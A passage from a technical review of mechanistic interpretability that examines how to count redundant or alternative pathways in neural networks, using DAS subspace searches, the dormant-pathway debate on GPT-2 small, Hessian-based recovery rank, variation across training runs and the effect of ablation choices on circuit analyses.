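|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | False | 75% |
| h₁ | 1.54 | False | 94% |
| y₁ | 1.88 | True | 100% |

The 75% in the first row comes from pairs for which the swap should not change the answer. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with the score when nothing is swapped.

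### What one search finds

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair matches. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for these two variables with an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73% and guessing would give 50%.

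An IIA of 100% does not show exactly what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair, to test whether it stored the first object separately. The IIA was 51%, so the subspace seems to hold only the comparison. They did the same with BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. One subspace appeared to store whether a word such as "taxi" implies another such as "car", again with an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation split this subspace into parts for the individual words with an IIA of up to 98%, so it held the two words rather than the relation between them.

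Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small for the direction that carries name position in the IOI task (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*). At the last token, the IIA was about 11% before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 70% after the layer. But no single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and L8H6 and L8H10, two of the S-inhibition heads, together scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the heads.

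The zeros are hard to interpret because IIA counts a swap only if it changes the model's answer. A head that moved the logit difference halfway would score 0%, the same as a head that did nothing. The heads could each contribute part of the effect, as in the ADDER circuit, or all be necessary, as in the AND circuit. Measuring the logit difference for each head would help distinguish these cases.

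### Searching again

DAS returns one subspace, and its score gives no sign of whether another would work as well. A possible way to count pathways is to repeat the search:

1. Find a subspace with a high IIA.
2. Search again among the directions at right angles to it, and continue until the IIA is no better than leaving the network alone.
3. Measure the angles between the subspaces.
4. Disable each subspace by setting it to its average over many prompts, then disable them together and calculate the interaction, as with joint ablation.

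This is a proposal, not an established method. The closest published step is the second rotation that Geiger and colleagues use to search inside the first subspace instead of outside it.

The toy circuit shows a problem with the proposal. If A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, their activations are always (0, 0) or (1, 1). DAS can then use the diagonal direction, which moves A and B together, and swapping it gives the right output in all three versions of the circuit. The only direction left is the difference between A and B, which is zero on every input, so swapping it does nothing. The repeated search therefore finds one pathway in each version, although the OR circuit has two.

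Searching in A alone gives more information:

| Case | Swap A and B together | Swap the difference | Change A from 0 to 1 | Change A from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Works | No effect | Works | Fails |
| AND | Works | No effect | Fails | Works |
| ADDER | Works | No effect | Halfway | Halfway |

In the OR case, changing A from 1 to 0 does not change the output because B still holds a 1. Noising and denoising have the same asymmetry. A search for copies therefore has to stay within separate components, which gives up the main advantage of DAS. It would also miss a backup that starts working only when A is missing, because a swap changes A's value without removing A.

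For these reasons, finding one subspace with a high IIA does not rule out others. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS and takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the causal hypothesis. The network can do so on the tested swaps and still have a second route to the same output.

### When are two subspaces the same?

Two searches can find the same subspace but describe it with different axes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies groups of coordinates that each represent one concept. The paper proves that changing the axes within a group preserves every causal model built on whole groups, as long as the researcher updates the match between groups and concepts. Researchers should therefore compare whole subspaces rather than individual directions. Mixing coordinates from different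 groups breaks at least one such causal model but can leave a given one intact, so an angle between two subspaces does not prove that they differ in function.

The size of the subspaces also affects the comparison. In the attention heads of layer 8, Wu and colleagues found that Boundless DAS used about 15% of the available dimensions for name position (roughly 114 of 768), but performed about as well as ordinary DAS with a single direction. A large subspace may contain many directions that the task does not need, and two large subspaces could overlap only in those directions. Before measuring angles, a researcher would have to shrink each subspace until removing any further direction lowered its IIA.

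Another option is to compare what the subspaces do. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested language models on texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained a subspace of at most four directions to control which color the model reports. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, fiction or the past, also controlled the model's reports in the others. Transfer scores were 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families, well above those of random subspaces. In a separate test, they found different subspaces for what a model reports and what it infers from a rule.

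Transfer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a small angle, but it is not proof. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) discusses a related method that translates one network's activations for use in another. The translated activations only have to be sufficient for the right behavior, so success does not show that both networks solve the task in the same way. The same limitation applies to transfer between two subspaces within one network.

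### Dormant pathways

A swap can also create a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x). The output is the third activation plus twice the second, which equals x. The third activation carries the signal, the first has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

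Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping the direction halfway between the first and second activations gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first activation differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second activation, which can affect the output but stays constant without an intervention. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

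The two directions are at right angles, so repeating the search would find both and give a count of two pathways. Testing the directions jointly corrects this count. If the inputs average zero, disabling either direction reduces the output to zero, so neither can replace the other. Swapping both at once gives an output of 9 instead of 5.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, which contributes almost nothing to IOI. They trained the direction to carry name position and tested it on new names and sentence templates. The table compares it with a direction in the residual stream after that layer. A drop above 100% means the model favors the repeated name on average.

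| What they swapped | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

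Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on activity that the MLP's output weights ignore, and swapping the whole MLP does not help. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 (an angle of about 39 degrees) with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, while random directions would be almost at right angles.

In another test, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the effect of the swap to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had a stronger effect than the original one. They expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Whatever such an MLP has learned, its activations vary with the information passing between the two components, and its output weights can influence later components.

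### The reply to the dormant-pathway objection

Wu and colleagues accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. If we choose different axes, the supposedly dormant direction carries one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. But they point out that in a transformer, the new axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream around it, and they think it unlikely that many strong signals cancel almost exactly.

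Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for ignored activity rejects directions that everyone accepts, but the accepted direction in their toy network passes if its length is restored, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues remove the ignored part of the third activation's direction and leave the shortened direction at less than length 1, so the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. They expect that restoring the length would make the discrepancy larger, but the swap then gives 5.

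The dormant direction passes too, so the test still can't separate the two. Without restored lengths, the dormant direction even does better than the accepted one, with an output of 2.6. The toy network is an extreme case because its output is a single number. The MLP in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so the test has more values to compare.

Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to a failure to find anything, since their own searches in a larger model reached an IIA of around 85%. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing behavior, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example starts from a near tie, whereas the logit difference on these IOI sentences averages about 3.3. A drop of 46.7% is therefore roughly 1.5 logits, which is a real effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

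For counting pathways, the random-weights test is the strongest evidence in this debate, because a direction that works equally well in an untrained MLP can't show whether training produced a second pathway. Wu and colleagues' objection is more convincing for a separate experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return the other fact's answer.

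Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where DAS is least likely to find a spurious pathway because no earlier component can bypass the stream at the same token position. But searching there makes pathways harder to count. Several S-inhibition heads write to the direction that Makelov and colleagues found, so the separate routes have already merged and DAS can't tell the copies apart.

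Even in the residual stream, activity outside the single direction affects the answer. Swapping that direction had a larger effect than swapping the entire stream, so other activity probably opposes it. When Makelov and colleagues allowed 100 directions, the share of flipped answers rose from 74.8% to 89%. The extra directions could provide another route or just strengthen the same signal. Disabling the directions separately and together would help distinguish these possibilities.

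### Why the map has to be simple

The definition of a match between a causal model and a network allows any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, not just a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any such map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, some activation produces it.

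A complicated map can itself do the computation we are looking for in the network. Suppose a layer stores two bits separately and a later layer works out whether they differ. A map can replace the first bit with a new coordinate that is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, while keeping the second bit. The map is reversible, and swapping the new coordinate changes the final answer exactly as the causal model predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100%, even though the layer has not compared the bits.

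Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. With nonlinear maps, they reached an IIA of 100% on IOI in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a task that involves comparing pairs of objects, the IIA exceeded 80% in random networks. Language models needed simpler maps as training went on, so the complexity of the map might still indicate something about what a network has learned.

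Restricting the map to rotations makes success informative because the search can fail again. A rotation only forms weighted sums, and no weighted sum of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. But linear maps reduce the problem without removing it. Geiger and colleagues had already tried ordinary DAS on untrained networks. In small networks, it could not raise the IIA above chance. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose because the search had many more random mechanisms to choose from.

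For this reason, Steele and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones and test whether their subspaces transfer to contexts outside the training data. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network would be another useful control, since it would show how many subspaces the method finds when the network has learned no pathways.

The restriction can also make a count too low. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. If one pathway stores a variable linearly and another stores it nonlinearly, a linear search may find only the first.

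### Activations that no prompt produces

A swap combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, first illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the top point gives a point outside the circle, about 1.41 times the radius from the center. They prove that, with enough swaps, some will land outside the region of natural activations unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

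They then measured the effect for three common methods, including Boundless DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters. With all three, the activations after the intervention differed from natural activations more than natural activations differed from each other.

Grant and colleagues do not think this invalidates the methods. The difference is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but harmful if it triggers a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer or changes behavior that the experiment does not test. They propose an extra training goal that keeps activations close to natural ones. Adding it reduced the difference in the 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, though they present it only as a first step.

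This remedy conflicts with the search for copies. In the toy circuit where A and B always agree, the only natural activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any test that changes A but not B produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a strict rule against unnatural activations would forbid it and leave only swaps that treat A and B as one unit. If A and B are different mechanisms, a researcher can avoid the conflict by finding prompts on which they naturally disagree.

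### Different mechanisms for different inputs

An intermediate IIA can mean that a causal model is roughly right for all inputs, or right for some and wrong for others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explored the second possibility in GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network could add any two of the numbers first, or all three at once. They wrote a causal model for each option and ran DAS with 256 directions at every layer.

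The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their sum by layer 11. Several causal models fitted partially in the layers between, and the one that adds the first two numbers fitted better than those that compute other partial sums. The causal model that adds all three at once scored 100% at every layer, but this is not evidence about the order of addition. Its variable is the final answer, so swapping it only requires a subspace large enough to carry everything that affects the output.

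Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined the causal models and let each input use the one that fits it best. For inputs that none of the models fit, they used a model without intermediate variables. Requiring a higher IIA leaves more inputs unexplained, but at every level of IIA the combination explained more inputs than a single causal model. This is a natural way to describe a network with several mechanisms. However, selecting the inputs on which a model works raises its IIA even if the model fits them only by chance, so the grouping has to be checked on new inputs.

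Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) include such a test in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly and find a subspace with DAS. They then link two inputs if swapping the subspace between them works in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

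The main example is GPT-2 small trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple facts about the input. This is an OR circuit with two branches. DAS found an early subspace that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. In most of the well-explained inputs, "p and q" is false, so the answer depends only on r. The subspace apparently carried r alone. If each fact is true half the time, a subspace that carried r perfectly and nothing else would score about 81%, close to the measured value.

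The remaining inputs were mostly those for which "p and q" is true. Swaps within this group also had a high IIA, but that is almost automatic because the answer is always "true". More usefully, swaps between the two groups often failed. Li and colleagues took these failures as a sign that the causal model was missing a variable, so they added "p and q" and searched again. They found a nearly perfect subspace for it, and another round led them to p.

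This procedure used the failures of a single subspace to recover both branches of an OR circuit, without disabling either branch. It worked because the branches respond to different facts, so some inputs use one branch and some use the other. Two copies that always agree would succeed and fail on the same inputs, so grouping the inputs could not separate them.

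## Measuring degeneracy in the weights and across training runs

Machine learning researchers also use "degeneracy" to mean the freedom to change a network's weights without changing its output, or the variety of solutions that appears when they train many networks on the same task. Both have precise measures, but these don't count the alternative pathways within a network.

### Weights that can change freely

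Suppose two neurons always have the same activation *x*, and the next layer adds them with weights *u* and *v*. The output is (*u* + *v*)*x*, so raising *u* by 0.1 and lowering *v* by 0.1 doesn't change it. A change to several weights in fixed proportions is a direction in weight space, and moving any distance in this direction leaves the output the same.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes several sources of free directions besides copies. For example, if two attention heads in the same layer always attend to the same positions, part of what one head carries can move to the other without affecting the output. If each head has 64 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, the pair can have 2 × 64², or 8,192, extra free directions. The two heads may still carry different information, so these directions do not show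 that either head could replace the other.

To find free directions, Bushnaq and colleagues compare an altered network with the original network instead of with the correct answers. Otherwise, two networks that made different mistakes could count as equivalent because their average error was the same. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, write this behavioral loss as

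L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ\*)‖²

Here θ\* stands for the weights of the trained network (the reference checkpoint), θ for the altered weights, and the sum runs over n inputs.

The behavioral loss is zero at θ\* and positive wherever the outputs differ. How steeply it rises near θ\* depends on its curvature. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Small steps change the outputs most along the leading eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues. In the example with two copies, moving along the leading eigenvector raises *u* and *v* together. Moving along the other eigenvector, which has an eigenvalue of zero, raises one and lowers the other.

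### The behavioral recovery rank

Matveev and colleagues count how many leading directions a network needs to perform well:

1. Choose a reference point θ₀, either all weights at zero or the weights before training.
2. Calculate the difference between the trained weights and the reference point.
3. Keep only the part of this difference that lies along the first k eigenvectors, and add it to θ₀.
4. Run the network with these weights and measure its performance.
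5. Find the smallest k at which performance reaches a chosen level. This is the behavioral recovery rank.

The researchers first tested the measure on a task of known complexity. A "teacher" network with 10 hidden neurons and random weights turned 10 inputs into 10 outputs, and "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce those outputs. Each added neuron gives a student 21 more parameters. On average, each added neuron raised the rank by 10.8 up to the teacher's width and by 1.7 beyond it. When the researchers estimated the width at which the increase slowed from the data instead of fixing it at 10, they got 9.5 neurons, with a 90% interval of 8.6 to 11.3.

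Whether the rank levels off depends on how much error the researcher accepts. At strict tolerances, it kept growing. Matveev and colleagues attribute this to many directions with slight curvature that begin to matter at those tolerances.

Matveev and colleagues found no flattening on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each and between 26,506 and 152,970 parameters. The rank remained a small fraction of the number of parameters but grew roughly in proportion to it, even though final accuracy stayed between 95.3% and 97.1%. They take this as a sign that wider networks have more directions that matter for behavior. The evidence is limited because they trained only one network per width and used accuracy thresholds of at most 92%, about what a simple linear classifier achieves.

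### Comparison with pruning

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing weights or neurons. Matveev and colleagues tried three pruning methods without retraining. The first removes the smallest weights, the second removes the weights that are least important according to the Hessian's diagonal, and the third removes whole neurons, choosing the least harmful one at each step. On the teacher–student task, all three methods kept more and more parameters as the students grew past the teacher's width. On MNIST, they also kept more parameters than the recovery rank.

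Matveev and colleagues conclude that much of the redundancy lies in combinations of weights, so methods that remove individual weights or neurons can't remove it. However, finding the recovery rank doesn't directly produce a smaller network, because each direction contains one number for every weight in the network.

Part of the gap arises because ordinary pruning doesn't adjust the remaining weights. In the example with two copies, let *u* and *v* both be 1/2. Removing A halves the output, but raising *v* to 1 restores it. When Matveev and colleagues recalculated the output weights after removing each neuron, the number of parameters left after pruning no longer grew with student width.

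Free directions also differ from pathways in that a pathway has to work with the network's existing weights. Free directions can show that B could perform A's function after the weights are adjusted, but ablation tests whether B does so without any adjustment.

### What changes the rank

Two networks that compute the same function can have different recovery ranks. Take a neuron with a positive input *x*, an incoming weight *w* and an outgoing weight *v*, so that its output is *wvx*. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) give the same output for every positive *x*. Each network's Hessian has a single direction with positive curvature, proportional to (*v*, *w*). With zero as the reference point, keeping only this direction in the first network recovers the weights (1, 1) and the full output. In the second network, it gives weights of about (0.24, 0.94) and only 22% of the output.

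Matveev and colleagues prove that such rescaling leaves the number of nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change the eigenvectors, and therefore the recovery rank. Differences in recovery rank between networks of different widths could thus partly reflect how training distributes the size of the weights. Ordering the directions by their predicted effect on the loss, instead of by curvature alone, roughly halved the recovery rank on the teacher–student task.

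The Hessian also describes the loss only for small changes around the trained weights, but keeping only a few directions can move the weights far from that point. Losses predicted from the Hessian were higher than the actual losses when few directions were kept. In students wider than the teacher, the predictions were too low when many directions were kept.

Changing a weight can change the output even where the loss has zero curvature. For example, if the loss rises as *w*⁴, its second derivative at *w* = 0 is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the range of weights with a loss below ε shrinks as ε gets smaller. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2) for a loss of *w*² and to ε^(1/4) for a loss of *w*⁴. The exponent is the learning coefficient, and twice its value is the effective number of parameters, which is 1 for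 *w*², 1/2 for *w*⁴ and 0 for a free direction.

All these measures average over many inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) instead looks for directions in weight space that researchers can remove on some inputs but not on others. These directions could help show which mechanism a network uses on a given input, though each can still combine weights from many components.

### Directions in the toy circuit

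The two-component circuit shows why the number of directions is not the number of pathways. Let *u* and *v* scale the outputs of A and B, with both equal to 1 in the trained circuit.

| Case | Output | Change in output per unit of *u* or *v* | Directions with curvature | Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | (*u* + *v*)/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1, or 2 if half the output is enough |
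| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *u* − *v*) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the AND and ADDER cases, the one direction raises *u* and *v* together and recovers the whole output from a reference point of zero. Because it mixes the two components, it does not show whether either is enough alone. In the OR case, small changes to *u* and *v* have no effect because the output has already reached its maximum. The Hessian is therefore zero and has no leading directions to count, even though the OR circuit is the one with two complete pathways.

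### Differences between trained networks

Solution degeneracy concerns whole networks. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from one step to the next. There were 50 networks, each with different random starting weights, in every condition. The four tasks were:

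- **Flip-flop:** remember the last nonzero signal on each of several channels.
- **Delayed discrimination:** decide which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger.
- **Sine wave generation:** produce a wave of a requested frequency.
- **Path integration:** track a position from speed and direction.

The researchers trained all networks on a given task to about the same error, then compared their weights, activity dynamics and behavior. They measured the difference in weights as the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible. To compare dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state, then compared the rules after allowing for rotations and reflections. To compare behavior, they doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and calculated the standard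 deviation of the networks' errors.

| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalty that favors sparse or low-rank weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The dynamics results support the idea that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the weights nevertheless differ more between training runs because harder tasks move them farther from their random starting points. Feature learning means that training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Huang and colleagues think overfitting may explain why stronger feature learning makes behavior on longer trials less consistent.

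As a control, they compared two halves of the activity of the same network. The resulting distances were about a tenth of those between networks, so the differences in dynamics were not just noise. Larger networks can rely more on their random starting features, so the main experiment held feature learning constant to prevent this. When feature learning was not held constant, the widest flip-flop networks had more varied dynamics rather than less. A measure that compares the networks' states but ignores their order in time also did not consistently follow the pattern in the table.

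The weight measure can also give a positive distance between networks that work identically. These networks use the tanh function, and tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*), so reversing the sign of a neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights, except its connection to itself, does not change the network's output. Reordering neurons does not undo this sign change, so the distance between the two versions can remain positive. The behavior measure can miss differences between networks, because its standard deviation is zero when they make different mistakes of the same average size.

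Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary with the same title, recommend that researchers looking for shared mechanisms use larger networks, harder tasks or stronger penalties, and that those modeling individual differences use smaller networks or weaker feature learning.

### Matching attention heads across runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for transformers in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 50 versions of each of their smaller models and five of each GPT-2 small configuration. For each head, they searched the same layer of every other version for the head with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged the similarity scores. An average of 1 means that every other version has a head with the same pattern.

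In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable and the least similar to other heads in their own layer. The residual stream varied much less between versions than the heads did. Weight decay, a training method that keeps weights small, made the heads more stable.

These scores do not measure how many copies of a head a network has, because several heads can match the same head. If one version has three identical previous-token heads and another has only one, all three can match it perfectly. Their stability is then 1, even though ablating a single head could have very different effects in the two versions.

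### Two populations of toy circuits

Suppose A and B are again two different ways of detecting a repeated word. Of 50 trained networks, half use only A and half use only B. The two halves behave differently on text that only one of the mechanisms can handle, but each network has only one pathway, and ablating it stops the network from detecting repeated words. Now suppose all 50 networks contain the same OR circuit with both A and B. They do not differ in weights, dynamics or behavior, so solution degeneracy is zero, but each network has two pathways.

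Paclet and Duprat point out that Huang and colleagues' three quantities, unlike the 1999 measure, are not defined for a single network. Researchers do not always distinguish degeneracy within one network from degeneracy across networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds structurally distinct solutions across training runs and concludes that "the trained network exhibits degeneracy". But finding different solutions across runs does not show that any one network contains several.

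Little variety between runs does not prove that few solutions exist, either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks trained with identical settings. But on the tasks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), training favors simple solutions so strongly that different networks learn effectively the same one, although others are possible.

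Comparing runs can still help researchers decide what to look for. If some networks rely on mechanism A and others on mechanism B, a researcher can search for both in a single network and test them with joint ablation.

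## How the choice of intervention, unit and inputs changes the count

Two researchers can correctly test the same trained network for the same behavior and still count different numbers of pathways. Paclet and Duprat argue that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation, and that there is nothing to measure without all three. They compare it to solubility, which is real but depends on the solvent.

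Experiments on language models involve more choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six for a single ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model; whether to cut components, connections or whole paths; what to replace the activations with; which token positions to include; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

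These choices affect whether a set of components counts as sufficient. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when they ablated everything else. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
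| Take replacements from single prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name | Higher |
| Calculate the average replacement from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The score depends on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging, because they become extreme when the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first gives the circuit a score of 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts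 on which the circuit behaves differently from the model.

### What replaces a removed component

Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carried. Replacing it with an average, or with its value on a similar prompt, keeps whatever is the same across those prompts. To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small must recognize that a name comes next and then choose the name. Zero ablation tests both steps, while replacing activations with their average over similar sentences tests only the choice of name. The two methods therefore count pathways for different tasks.

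Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a compiled model whose correct circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head only the position, which doesn't depend on the characters. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, which suggests that it isn't part of the circuit, whereas zeroing it removes the position information, which suggests that it is. An earlier comparison of three search methods had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but had run the methods with replacements from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

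The replacement value can also change the result of a joint ablation. In the two-component toy circuit, suppose A and B both write 1 on half of all prompts and both write 0 on the rest. On a prompt where both write 1, removing both lowers the output by these amounts on average:

| Case | Zero | Average value | Values from one random prompt | Values from two random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
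| AND | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Replacing both A and B with their averages leaves the OR circuit's output intact, because the two halves add up to 1, which is enough for the full output. A researcher who used only averages would conclude that A and B are not a cut set, and might look for a third pathway that doesn't exist. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scores, stating that the distribution of replacement values defines what the scores measure.

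In a trained model, changing the replacement can make a search return a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by using EAP-IG, a gradient-based search, to find circuits for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows four of their circuits. The numbers of shared connections are calculated from the overlap scores they report, and the error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

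| Replacement value | How the search combines scores across prompts | Connections | Shared with the first circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Value on the corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Average for each token position | Sum | 33 | 14 | 41% |
| Value on the corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 3 | 20% |

The 16-connection circuit lies entirely inside the first one, so it is a smaller version of that circuit and not an alternative. The 10-connection circuit is a better candidate, since it has about the same error as the first circuit but shares only three connections with it. On IOI, however, the same settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits mostly fail to reproduce the model's behavior, we can't use the differences between them to count the pathways that produce it.

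Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings. They tried nine noise levels in GPT-2 small, from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. A component's measured role depends on how much the corrupted prompt differs from the original.

### Where one unit ends

The number of pathways also depends on what the researcher treats as one part. In the earlier example of a neuron with four inputs, from *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024), the choice between "redundant" and "degenerate" depended on whether connection strength counted as part of the structure.

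In this example, each input has a numerical strength, and the neuron fires when the strengths of its active inputs add up to more than the threshold.

| Input strengths | Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Most sets without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Each input alone | 4 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 with any other input; the other three together | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 alone; any two of the others | 2 |

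Every row has four minimal sufficient sets, but the number of separate pathways is 4, 1 or 2. If a researcher merges the two weakest inputs into one unit of strength 0.7, then at the 0.6 threshold there are only two minimal sufficient sets, the 0.8 input alone and the merged unit alone. The input of strength 0.5 belongs to neither, so it appears useless, even though it could make the neuron fire when combined with either one of the merged inputs.

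Attention heads raise the same problem. If a researcher treats all the name movers and backups as one unit, the results won't show any substitution between them. If the researcher divides each head into its query, key and value inputs, two pathways can run through the same head without sharing an input. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is specified. Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and cutting connections instead changed the circuit's score.

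### Which output, and how much of it

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%. With B disabled, A alone gives 89% and 11%. With A disabled, B alone gives 55% and 45%. If preserving the behavior means preferring "Mary", the network has two pathways. If it means staying close to the original probabilities, A qualifies because its KL divergence is 0.0005, but B probably doesn't because its divergence is 0.29.

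The logit difference compares only the two names, so it can stay the same while both become improbable and the model's top answer becomes "the". A route that preserves the logit difference therefore may not preserve the model's tendency to answer with a name.

Gong and colleagues show how much the output measure can matter. They removed GPT-2 small's three name movers together with eight other heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the eight documented backups. A lower number in the first two columns means a closer match. The last column shows how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

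| Eight heads removed with the name movers | Distance in logit difference | Distance in all probabilities (KL) | Change on unrelated text (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Top eight by a ratio version of that score | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Next eight by conditional co-ablation | 2.03 | 1.38 | 0.86 |
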